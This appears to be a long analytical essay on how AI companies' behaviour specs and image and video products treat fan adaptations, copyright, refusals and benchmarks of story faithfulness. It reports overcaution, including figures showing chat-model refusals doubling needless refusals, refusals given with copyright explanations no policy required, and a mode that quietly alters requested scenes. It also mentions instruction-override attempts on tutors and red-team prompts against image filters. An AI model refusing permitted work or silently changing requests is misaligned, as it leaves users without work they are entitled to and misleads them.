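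Suppose a company builds a study app for *King Lear* on one of OpenAI's models and instructs the model to keep to Shakespeare's plot, including every death. A pupil who, like Samuel Johnson, can't bear Cordelia's death asks for a last scene in which she lives. No root or system rule forbids the scene, since the play is out of copyright and the request is harmless. But the developer's instruction does forbid it and outranks the pupil's request, so the model should not write it. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions wouldn't help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a pupil tries that on an algebra tutor whose developer wants it to give only hints, and the right response is another hint.

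The model shouldn't hide the conflict either. In another example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment counts as a violation because it misleads the user. By the same reasoning, the study app shouldn't give the pupil a scene in which Cordelia dies as though the pupil had asked for that. It could say that it can't change the ending here and offer to discuss Nahum Tate's version, in which Cordelia lives. A developer can restrict even this openness by explicitly marking its instructions as confidential.

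Cordelia would live if the developer had given no instruction about endings. If the developer had required happy endings, a pupil who wanted Shakespeare's ending would not get it. The ranking protects the developer's choices, and any protection for the play is incidental.

OpenAI's defence is that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument holds for *King Lear*, because the pupil can easily get her scene from any general chatbot. It is weaker for a studio that licenses its characters to one official chatbot and sues other companies that offer them.

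### Guessing which version somebody wants

The 2026 text, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, describes two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful where people have failed to foresee something. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but shouldn't treat its prediction that the user will change their mind as a decision the user has already made.

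A parent might ask for a faithful script of "The Little Mermaid" for a school play. The model might infer from an earlier chat about an Ariel costume that the parent means Disney's version. Or it might guess that a thoughtful parent would prefer Andersen's ending after reading both. The second guess is more high-minded, but it is also closer to what OpenAI warns against, because it relies on what the parent would want after learning more, which the parent hasn't asked to do.

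The model has to do some guessing, because "faithful" leaves too much open. But the passage warns against deciding *privately*, and a guess that the parent can see and correct imposes much less on them. In the 2025 text, when somebody asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different one. The model could say just as briefly whether it is following Andersen's tale or Disney's film.

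Another part of the revision, OpenAI's new guidance on using context such as past conversations and memories, seems to conflict with this. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use what it knows about someone without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request, and should blend the information in silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for a dinner suggestion, but if a model remembers that the parent likes happy endings and supplies one, it has decided what "faithful" means without telling the parent.

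OpenAI does limit this sort of inference for opinions. According to Newsroom America, the model may take a side when a user explicitly asks, but shouldn't assume the user wants it to just because it thinks they would like the answer. This limit doesn't obviously apply to fiction, since the 2025 text exempts creative work from the default of an objective point of view.

### What the model owes to creators

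The 2025 text has a root rule that the model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. In the two examples under this rule, the model declines to print the lyrics of a protected song and to get around a newspaper's paywall. In a third example, elsewhere in the document, a developer tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full. When a user asks for *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*, the model should still refuse, because a developer can't override a root rule. It offers a summary, a list of characters or an analysis of the themes instead.

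All three requests are for an existing text. None is for a sequel, a new ending or a borrowed character, so readers can only guess how the rule applies to most of what fans want. Offering a summary instead of the full book, as OpenAI's example suggests, isn't entirely safe either. ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* is already in dispute before Judge Stein. The summary offered in OpenAI's example is meant to be concise, but the example doesn't specify how much detail would be too much.

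The wording also combines interests that can conflict. When Eros gave *Raanjhanaa* a new ending, respecting the intellectual property meant deferring to the studio, even though respecting the creator arguably meant listening to Rai. If BuzzFeed asked a model for a script about Cuppy, the company would have the rights, but Brantz would have a grievance. OpenAI doesn't explain which interest comes first, or whether "respect" extends to an author's wishes that no law enforces.

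This rule probably changed little in the 2026 revision. Newsroom America's account of the changes covers context, agency, social norms, side effects and style, but doesn't mention creators. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a smaller revision in August, mostly about teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of law when it explains what root rules are for, which if anything strengthens the case for keeping a copyright rule at that level.

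However, such a rule is hard to apply to a tribute story, because the model would need to know where the user lives and what she plans to do with the story, and then predict how a court there would decide.

### Text that the user pastes in

Another root rule in the 2025 text makes an exception to OpenAI's own prohibitions when a user asks a model to transform content the user has supplied. It applies only to content that OpenAI classes as *restricted* or *sensitive*. Restricted content includes dangerous instructions, private personal data and the protected works covered by the rule on creators. Sensitive content includes erotica, gore and hateful material. The rule never permits sexual content involving minors. A model does not need the exception to transform a user's own harmless story or Andersen's tale.

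Where the exception applies, the model may do limited tasks such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising, formatting or correcting the grammar. It may use only what the user has put in the chat, so a title or a link isn't enough. It shouldn't add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts. For example, the model can translate a protected song that a user pastes in, but it can't supply the rest from memory if the user pastes in only the first verse.

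OpenAI reasons that if someone already has a text, transforming it does little extra harm. That is plainly right for its example, a tourist who wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, but the reasoning is weaker for novels. A reader who pastes in a whole thriller and gets it back in German has a translation she didn't have before, and the author might have hoped to sell her a German edition.

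OpenAI also tells the model to assume the user has "the rights and permissions to provide the content", because its terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. This is narrower than assuming the user has the right to adapt the work, let alone publish the result. A model could hardly check either. OpenAI acknowledges that the model often lacks the context to judge, and says it may block requests or act on complaints by other means.

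The assumption clearly benefits the reader who pasted each chapter of a fan fiction serial into ChatGPT. If she had asked for a summary, the model would have had no reason to ask whether the writer minded. But she asked for the next chapter, which is new material, so the exception doesn't cover it. OpenAI doesn't necessarily forbid it, though. That depends on whether a continuation fails to "respect creators", and the examples don't settle that.

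The 2025 text also has a user-level default, "Avoid overstepping", that comes much closer to fidelity in the critics' sense. When someone asks the model to transform a text, it should not change anything they didn't ask it to change. In the worked example, a user asks the model only to add labels for the types of data to computer code that has a likely bug. The model should leave the bug alone and, in a chat, also point it out. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists an earlier version, about being helpful "without overstepping", among the original defaults.

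OpenAI's default protects the parts of a text that nobody asked to change. A model following it would keep Andersen's last lines about naughty children when translating "The Little Mermaid", even if it could tell that many modern parents dislike them. It could mention to a parent that they might want to cut those lines. The default is much harder to apply to a film script or a version for five-year-olds, because the request calls for changes without specifying which, and people disagree about which parts it covers. A parent may want the scene where the mermaid's tongue is cut out removed from a bedtime story, or it may be the detail the child remembers and asks for.

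### Easy examples

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Spec is that many of its added examples have "overdetermined answers". The considerations in each of these examples favor the same answer, so the examples don't show a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in March, when it wrote that its examples were often about "a hard prompt near an important decision boundary".

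Mowshowitz's criticism also applies to the older examples on creators, though he wasn't writing about fiction. Hardly anyone who accepts copyright thinks a chatbot should print a new novel in full on request. A more useful example would have a user paste in an unfinished serial, with the author's plea against AI still at the top, and ask how it ends. Another could have a user ask for a "canon" scene about Chewbacca without specifying whether the old novels count. Reasonable people at OpenAI might disagree about how the model should respond, so readers of the Spec would learn something from the answers OpenAI chose.

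OpenAI can fairly reply that no document could include every case. It limits the number of examples, uses broader tests for other cases, and doesn't publish every internal policy distinction. So it may have considered sequels, or trained its models on them, without publishing a rule. Constantin also reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so even a perfect example wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour.

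But OpenAI itself gives a good reason to want more guidance. It argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If a user asks only for a shorter version of Andersen's mermaid story and ChatGPT adds a wedding for her, that looks like a bug under "Avoid overstepping". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same wedding is a bug when the user has asked for "a faithful film".

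### Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI

Anthropic calls its behaviour document for Claude a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic set a few absolute prohibitions, such as on biological weapons, and otherwise mostly explained its reasons and asked Claude to use judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

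Anthropic also ranks the people giving instructions. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (Anthropic's word for developers), and then users, though operators can't remove some protections for users. Claude should follow an operator's unexplained restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. A study app has an obvious reason to keep Cordelia dead, so here too the model would probably refuse the pupil's request. But Claude should always be willing to tell her that it can't help with this in the app, even if it can't say why, so that she can look elsewhere.

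The constitution gives Claude considerations to weigh on creative work and intellectual property. Anthropic treats creative projects as valuable and lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an overcautious model. Claude should care about creators' rights and not help people infringe them, but should recognise that most engagement with existing works, including analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate. This guidance is more informative than OpenAI's sentence because it identifies some uses that are usually fine, but it doesn't mention affectionate sequels, which fans probably write much more often than parodies.

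Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's "Avoid overstepping" is an instruction to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For instance, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. Both rules concern what the user wants. Anthropic's January text has no rule on canon, on authors' unenforceable wishes or on which telling of the *Ramayana* to use.

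A model that uses judgment could take a novelist's plea into account without a rule about novelists. But two users who make the same request may get different answers, with no rule to cite if they complain. OpenAI gives predictability as one reason for writing explicit policies. Its Model Spec has so little detail on continuations, though, that users don't get much predictability from it either.

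Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list harmful outputs to avoid, such as dangerous instructions and sexually explicit material, with some allowance for artistic purposes. A separate prohibited-use policy bars people from using Google's AI to violate others' intellectual property rights. That policy puts the duty on the user and offers little guidance on what Gemini should do when an author, an owner and a reader want different endings.

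SpaceXAI, then called xAI, began publishing some of Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to them made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Those instructions dealt mostly with search tools, tone and political claims. The company's acceptable use policy also prohibits users from infringing copyright. Musk promised an *Odyssey* that would be "true to the art of Homer", but he was describing one production, and these published rules don't define what Grok should do to meet that standard if someone else asks for it.

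## What do models refuse to make, and whose objections do the refusals serve?

Published rules leave so much open that people mostly find out what a product will make by asking for it. A parent who wants ten pictures to go with "The Little Mermaid" might get eight, plus two messages that the request may break a policy. These messages seldom make clear whether the problem was the knife, the bare skin or the resemblance to Ariel. The reason matters because a refusal over Ariel protects Disney, while a refusal over the knife aims to protect a child, or at least the AI company's reputation.

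### Where a request can stop

The most detailed public account of these checks is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a report on risks and tests released with ChatGPT's new image generator that March. A request can fail at three points. First, the chat model reads it and may decline to start a picture. If the model goes ahead, classifiers (programs trained to sort material into categories) check the request and may block it. Once the picture exists, another model that OpenAI trained to reason about its policies checks the picture and may withhold it. Only the first is a refusal by the chat model, and the other two are filters.

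The same image model can also behave differently in two products. In *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, Avram Piltch compared ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing when both used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. ChatGPT refused to draw either character, while Bing drew both of them smoking. Microsoft replied that artists, celebrities and organisations could use a form to ask for limits on such images. Here the business running the product decided what to refuse, though users tend to say that "the AI" refused.

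OpenAI measured two kinds of mistake by the 2025 generator: showing pictures that OpenAI's policies forbid and refusing requests that they allow. The tests used conversations in which outside testers tried to get around the rules, machine-written conversations with the same aim, and prompts resembling real use.

| Test prompts | Forbidden pictures shown, filters only | The same, with model refusals added | Allowed requests refused, filters only | The same, with model refusals added |
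|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse as well cut forbidden pictures by about a third but more than doubled needless refusals, to about one in seven allowed requests. On realistic prompts, needless refusals stayed below 1%. A request for a picture of the sea witch cutting out the mermaid's tongue is probably more like the testers' prompts than like ordinary use, so people who illustrate grim stories may meet many more refusals than the last row suggests. OpenAI didn't report results for fiction separately. It also counted a refusal as needless only when its own policy allowed the picture, so we can't tell from these figures whether the policy is too strict.

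OpenAI said it wanted to refuse less. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm. Mowshowitz, who usually reads system cards for evidence of catastrophic risk, wrote in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* that for an image model he would be "taking a firm stand against the Fun Police".

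It has since become harder to check whether OpenAI is succeeding, because its newer cards have no figures for needless refusals, such as blocking a parent's harmless picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those. The test counts a blocked picture as a safe result, so a product that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that about 1% of such prompts got a forbidden picture past the newer filters.

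### Why a scene can pass as prose and fail as a picture

A chatbot will very probably retell the whole of Andersen's tale without complaint. An image product could stop at several of the same scenes.

| Scene | Likely ground for stopping | Why the picture is harder |
|---|---|---|
| The witch cuts out the mermaid's tongue | Violence | Andersen gets through it in a few words; a picture has to show the mouth |
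| The mermaid, a teenager, wakes on land unclothed and wraps herself in her hair | Sexual content and the protection of minors | A reader passes over the detail; an illustrator has to make sure the hair covers her |
| She leaps from the ship | Self-harm | The leap may fill the frame, with no hint of the spirits who receive her |
| The heroine has red hair and a green tail | Copyright | Two adjectives in a story take little from Disney; a drawing may reproduce its design |
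| The prince has a living actor's face | Reputation | The picture could pass for a photograph of him |

Some of this comes from different rules for text and images. The 2025 Model Spec lets OpenAI's models write erotica or gore where a creative context makes it appropriate. For images, OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts". It also tries to prevent erotic images, and names no exception for fiction. So a woodcut of the witch with her knife should get through more easily than an image resembling a film still, which restricts people who want to film a story more than people who want to illustrate one.

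OpenAI has a decent reason for being stricter with realistic pictures. It warns in its 2026 cards that more realistic images could make more convincing fakes of real people and events, whereas readers don't mistake a written sentence about a mermaid for evidence. But the same filters have to handle both fake news photographs and fairy-tale pictures. A monitor that can reason about a prompt's purpose should distinguish them better than a list of banned words would. It still needs information about what the scene is for, which a user who asks for one picture at a time may never have provided.

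OpenAI's tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include a miscellaneous category of things to guard against, among them religious figures and religious satire. OpenAI doesn't explain which pictures of religious figures it would block. A chatbot summarising *Journey to the West* can hardly leave out the Monkey King's insult to the Buddha, and a filter that blocked a picture of that scene would make the adaptation more pious than the novel.

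A product can also alter a scene without refusing it. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn a forbidden request into a safe one where it can. In the tests this mode produced forbidden pictures 6.7% of the time, against 22.0% in the standard mode. A parent illustrating Andersen might get a witch and a mermaid having a tense conversation. That is probably more useful than an error message, but after a refusal the parent at least knows that something is missing. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card whether users are told about the change.

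### A living artist and his studio

The March 2025 card also contained the rule about artists. ChatGPT could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, and OpenAI wrote that this had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community". So it made ChatGPT refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* traces the idea to the 2023 card for DALL-E 3.

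Within a day or so, users were turning family photographs and old internet jokes into scenes that looked like films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a Ghibli-style portrait of himself on X, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI told reporters that the rule allowed "broader studio styles", which people had used for "delightful and inspired original fan creations".

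Mashable (2025) then asked ChatGPT to redo a picture in the style of Hayao Miyazaki, and it declined. Miyazaki co-founded Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, so most people would struggle to tell the two styles apart. The refusal depended on which name the user typed. Even for Ghibli's style, *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that some of The Decoder's attempts produced pictures and others produced copyright warnings. The site suspected that the warnings reflected a tendency of the language model rather than an intended restriction. If so, some users received a legal explanation for a refusal that no policy required.

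There is a case for treating individual artists differently from studios. Hundreds of people build a studio's style, and copyright doesn't generally protect style. An illustrator who works alone has more to lose if a program can imitate her style on request. An expert quoted by GZERO Media says a court may also be less willing to find fair use if a company optimises and markets a model to imitate a particular author, because that does more damage to the author's market.

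But the rule about living artists fits neither copyright nor fame very well. Maurice Sendak died in 2012, so it doesn't cover him, although *Where the Wild Things Are* will be in copyright for decades. Miyazaki is alive, but users could get his best-known style by naming his employer. Critics of the trend often quoted him calling AI animation "an insult to life itself". He said that in 2016 about a demonstration of a writhing, zombie-like figure, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about family portraits, though he probably wouldn't like them.

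The rule also treats style as separable from the rest of a film. On 28 March 2025 the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture, with soft colours and rounded faces, of a woman weeping as an immigration officer arrested her. Anyone who loves the films for their sympathy with frightened people would call its tone unfaithful. No rule about artists' names could have caught that.

It is unclear how much of the rule survives. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no section on artists' styles, and their published tests have no copyright category. The company may still refuse requests for an artist's style without reporting it, but if so, the protection has gaps. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) recounts an investigation by the journalism site Nieman Lab. A fan of Dolly Parton asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" of the singer.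 The image, which went viral, had the signature of Brendan Loper, who draws for the magazine. Nieman Lab found forged signatures of more than 15 of the magazine's cartoonists.

The fan had named a magazine but no artist, so the request was acceptable under the reasoning of March 2025. The signature caused a different harm from the style, because it presented the joke to strangers as Loper's. After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began showing a warning for requests that mentioned *The New Yorker*, but it kept signing some generic cartoons with real cartoonists' names.

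### Sora and the Disney licence

OpenAI changed its policy on characters within days of launching its Sora video app on 30 September 2025. It had told studios that their characters could appear unless the owners opted out. Videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu soon spread across the app, and the studios protested. On 3 October Altman promised owners "more granular control", including the power to block a character entirely. He wrote that many owners liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how people could use their characters.

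An owner with a legal department can manage under either an opt-out or an opt-in policy. For everyone else, the default largely decides whether their characters can be used. An illustrator who has never heard of Sora is treated as agreeing under an opt-out policy and as declining under an opt-in one. Real people's families also had to complain. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers "doing outlandish things" only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

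Disney first objected, then licensed its characters. On 11 December 2025 it announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora's users make short videos with them, and a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. WDWInfo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora, Ending Disney's $1B Deal* reports that the agreement covered more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. It excluded actors' faces and voices, so a fan could have used a drawn Luke Skywalker but not Mark Hamill's likeness or voice. According to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*, a selection of the videos would have appeared on Disney+, so someone would have had to choose which fans' versions to show alongside the films.

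Disney's sample clips showed a user holding a lightsaber, surfing with the alien Stitch and lining up at a racetrack beside the talking car Lightning McQueen. In each clip the fan is a guest in a cheerful place, and nothing the fan does changes a story. The clips were sensible advertising, and they fairly reflected what owners tend to want from fan fiction, but fans want much more from it.

Under the controls Altman described, a rights holder could let users show Ariel surfing but not dying. The model would refuse a user who asked for Andersen's ending with Disney's heroine, and the user might mistake the refusal for a safety rule or a technical limit. If Mitchell's estate had licensed Scarlett O'Hara to a video app, it could have used the app's settings to enforce the conditions it put to Pat Conroy, with no novelist to argue. Users couldn't have made a parody that broke those conditions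 in the app, so no court would have considered whether it was fair use.

The licence affected other companies' products too. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in the same month, partly about its image generators. Creative Collaboration's *Gemini won't let you make images with Disney characters* (2026) reports that by February Google's Gemini was blocking requests for Disney characters, while the agreement with OpenAI gave ChatGPT and Sora exclusive rights to generate them.

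MediaPost's *Snow White and the Seven Prompts* describes a columnist's attempts in December to get an unsuitable Snow White out of ChatGPT, Sora and Gemini. ChatGPT refused despite the new licence, though Disney's characters weren't due to arrive until early 2026. Gemini suggested going back to Sora and asking for a figure who only resembled Snow White. Sora then accepted a request for a tired, generic princess in a tattered blue and yellow dress, rudely shooing away woodland animals in front of a castle marked "SOLD". The joke about Disney still worked quite well without the name. The Brothers Grimm published Snow White's story in 1812, and Disney owns only what its film added, so a product that blocks requests just for using the name gives Disney more protection than copyright does.

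On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, and Disney and OpenAI began winding down their partnership. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI wanted to simplify its products, and the deal had consisted of stock warrants, with no cash licence fee. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September for the developer service. Disney said it would look for other AI platforms that "respect IP and the rights of creators". The agreement might have set the pattern for official fan videos, but it ended after three months for reasons that had little to do with fans or artists.

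### Characters nobody asked for

Image and video models can still generate a character when its name is blocked. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How Not to Generate Them* (He et al., 2024) tested these models with popular characters from various studios and countries. It scored each picture on how closely it resembled the protected character and whether it still matched what the user wanted. The generic words "videogame" and "plumber" together consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The study also found that having a language model rewrite the prompt, as DALL-E did, wasn't enough protection by itself.

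Those models are long out of date, and the experiment can't show how often today's products do this. But it identifies a problem for anyone adapting an old story that has a famous modern version. A parent might ask for Andersen's mermaid and describe only a girl with a fish's tail looking up at a ship. If the image model's training data contains far more pictures of Ariel than of any other mermaid, it may draw Ariel, and the output filter may then block the picture as Disney's. The parent would be refused on copyright grounds even though she didn't ask for Ariel and Andersen's story is in the public domain.

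Some refusals extend beyond specific characters to general styles. The training company Wise Owl asked four chatbots for a heroic poster of Sheapey, a toy sheep, in the style of a Marvel comic. Only Gemini raised copyright concerns. Heroic poses and bold colours are common across comics, and nobody was likely to mistake Sheapey for a Marvel character. One prompt proves little about Gemini in general, though.

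### Who gets protected

Legal risk explains much of what models refuse to make. Gemini began blocking Disney's characters within about two months of a lawyer's letter. The blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* observed in 2025 that ChatGPT made Ghibli-style pictures but refused anything hinting at *Star Wars*, and guessed that OpenAI thought it had a better chance in court against a smaller company than against Disney or Nintendo. That is speculation, and there may be a more innocent explanation, since Ghibli's look is a style and Darth Vader is a protected character. But that explanation doesn't account for a 2026 test of fake news items, described by Notebookcheck, in which ChatGPT could recreate the branding of the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and Correctiv but not that of *The New York Times* or the BBC. OpenAI didn't answer when asked why.

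The rule on living artists is hard to explain by legal risk alone, because copyright mostly permits what the rule forbids. OpenAI's explanation is that artists were upset, and public complaints also preceded the changes over King, Sora's characters and *The New Yorker*. Companies can't reasonably be expected to foresee every objection, and they can defend these changes as learning from experience. OpenAI said it keeps refining its style policy in response to "real-world use and feedback". But a policy refined this way will mostly serve people whose feedback reaches the company.

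None of these refusals seems to follow from a view about faithfulness. ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Miyazaki's style didn't depend on whether the pictures kept his sympathy for children, and Disney's sample clips put Stitch on a surfboard with a stranger. The closest thing to a faithfulness test in the cards is a 2025 test of whether the image model changed people's expected appearance without being asked, with prompts such as "the founding fathers". The pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL-E 3. But OpenAI still wanted the model to follow a user who specified something historically inaccurate. That is a reasonable way to treat the user, but it means the test doesn't protect a story's author.

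Axel Scheffler, who drew the Gruffalo, a popular picture-book monster, has a better chance than most illustrators of being heard. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* reported on 3 November 2026 that he had seen AI pictures of the creature in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. TechRadar noted that his complaint concerns recognisable new pictures of a character at least as much as the use of his drawings in training. A rule against imitating living artists' styles might cover a prompt that names Scheffler, but a five-year-old would name only the Gruffalo, and the rule much less clearly covers that prompt.

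Other illustrators depend on a larger company to defend their work. The German publisher Carlsen has sued OpenAI over *Das NEINhorn*, a series of picture books about a unicorn who says no, alleging that ChatGPT can reproduce detailed copies. In the International Publishers Association's *German publisher Carlsen files lawsuit against OpenAI*, the author, Marc-Uwe Kling, and the illustrator, Astrid Henn, both object to the use of their work, and Henn says such drawings often take months. An illustrator who publishes her own books has no publisher to sue for her. Sarah McIntyre, who writes and draws for children, complained in *AI & Copyright* about British proposals that would require illustrators to opt out if they didn't want AI trained on their work, and couldn't imagine doing all the tracking down this would involve. Her point about training applies equally to Microsoft's form and Sora's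 first policy, each of which covered only one company's products.

Obscurity protects some creators a little, because a model that has hardly seen an illustrator's work can't imitate it from her name. But OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* advertises that the model can learn from pictures a user uploads, so a reader with a scanned page could supply what the training data lacked. Fan artists are in the same position, and they usually can't afford a lawyer. The singers and villagers who kept the tellings of the *Ramayana* going have no single person who could fill in a form on their behalf.

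A few protections wouldn't depend on anyone complaining. For example, a product could leave any real artist's signature off pictures the artist didn't make. That would have spared Loper some strange messages, and the Dolly Parton fan, who never asked for his name, could still have had her cartoon.

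## Can faithfulness to a story be measured?

A company that wants its model to stay close to a source work needs a way to tell whether it does. Researchers have built many tests for this since 2024. Most reduce one part of faithfulness to tasks with a right answer and count how often a model gets them right. This works well for events and for what a character knows, but much less well for tone or theme.

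### Checking a story against a list of facts

The most direct method is to break the source work into short claims. For Andersen's "The Little Mermaid" these might include "the witch cuts out the mermaid's tongue", "the prince marries another woman" and "the mermaid throws the knife into the sea". A person or a language model then marks each claim as present, missing or contradicted in the new version. The score is the share of claims marked present.

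The check can also run the other way, from the new version back to the source. *StoryLens* (2026), which is about rewriting stories to suit a reader's taste, measures the share of claims in the rewrite that the wider story either supports or doesn't contradict. If a rewrite gives the mermaid a pet seahorse, that addition passes. This rule makes sense for a continuation, which has to add things, but a retelling could pass while leaving out the soul. *StoryLens* therefore has a second score that compares who does what to whom in the old and new passages.

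*FilmWorld* (Zuo, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) scores a film's "novel fidelity" separately from how it looks and whether it is internally consistent. The source texts are only about 1,000 to 3,000 English words long, so the scores are weak evidence of fidelity to a whole novel.

Long stories also contain contradictions, which matters for anyone who wants a model to write a last volume. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write 2,000 stories of up to about 10,000 words, 432 of them continuations of a given opening. A checking model then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of every contradiction it found. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, against 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both models date from 2025).

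To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. It found 550, while two professional web novelists paid to read the same stories found 171. Machines are evidently better than people at finding such errors, but the result also suggests that many of them wouldn't bother a reader. The checker also can't tell a mistake from a twist, so it might well mark down the ending of *Atonement*, where Briony admits that she made up the lovers' reunion.

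The counts also depend heavily on the judge. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that the error rate for an early version of their system seemed to fall by roughly 40% when its stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and again at 100,000. This happened because the judge had stopped listing every error, not because the writing had improved. They now have the judge check about the last 10,000 words against the whole story and report only the contradictions that surface in those words. On this measure, a model that wrote each chapter from a running summary made 9.2 errors per 10,000 words in short stories and 11.8 in book-length ones. When the same model used a structured record of characters, past events and unkept promises, its error rate rose only from 6.4 to 7.2.

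Both studies tested an older story-writing system called DOME. Li and colleagues counted about 1 error per 10,000 words, while Wan and Chen, using a similar count, found 6.9 or 9.6, depending on which model DOME ran on. The studies also used different prompts and models, but Wan and Chen's stricter judge probably explains much of the gap. Error rates from studies with different judges shouldn't be compared.

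### What a character knows, and what they would do

A portrayal can be unfaithful because the character knows too much. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 14 characters from four series, including *Harry Potter*. It places a character at a moment in the plot, such as Harry in his first year at school, and asks a question, such as who his wife is. Each question's label records whether the event is in the character's future and, if not, whether the character was there. A judging model receives the label and marks the answer right or wrong.

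GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 64.5% of questions correctly overall and only 46% of those about the future. When Ahn and colleagues had it first work out when the event happened and who was present, the scores rose to 82% and 94.5%. But its personality score, given by another model on a seven-point scale, fell from 6.26 to 6.02. Ahn and colleagues think the judging model gave higher marks to answers that revealed more. A first-year Harry who says he has no idea what you're talking about is more accurate, but that answer leaves less chance to show his personality.

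The best current models are much better at a related task. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which a character is near a secret but can't hear or understand it. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character doesn't speak Spanish, but the model playing the character can read it. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so Zhang can subtract lucky guesses. A score of 0 means the secret never gets out, and 100 means it always does.

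Eleven models with downloadable weights averaged 67 for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. One character complained, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 or lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 on the main language test, but 3 when it reasoned for longer.

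Small changes in presentation could undo a good result. Google's Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Most of the models that leaked could still correctly identify what the character had perceived when asked directly. *CHARM* (2026), a test with characters from several cultures, distinguishes failing to recognize such a limit from failing to keep to it. It also points out that earlier tests mostly used Western characters. Zhang found that the leaks stopped when the model received only what the character could perceive, so a developer can fix much of this problem without a better model.

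It is harder to say what a character would *do*. *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (2025) has models predict the next action of 83 characters in 5,141 scenes taken from fan wikis. Comparing the predictions with what happened in the story is simple, but characters could often have done something else without anyone finding it odd.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, also ask how characters would act in situations that the author never wrote. In one, a former bully contacts Harry after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse if he is early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree later on. A judging model scores each answer from 1 to 100 against a reference answer for that stage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 52.4 when given only the character and the chapter, and 62.4 when also given a written account of how the character changes.

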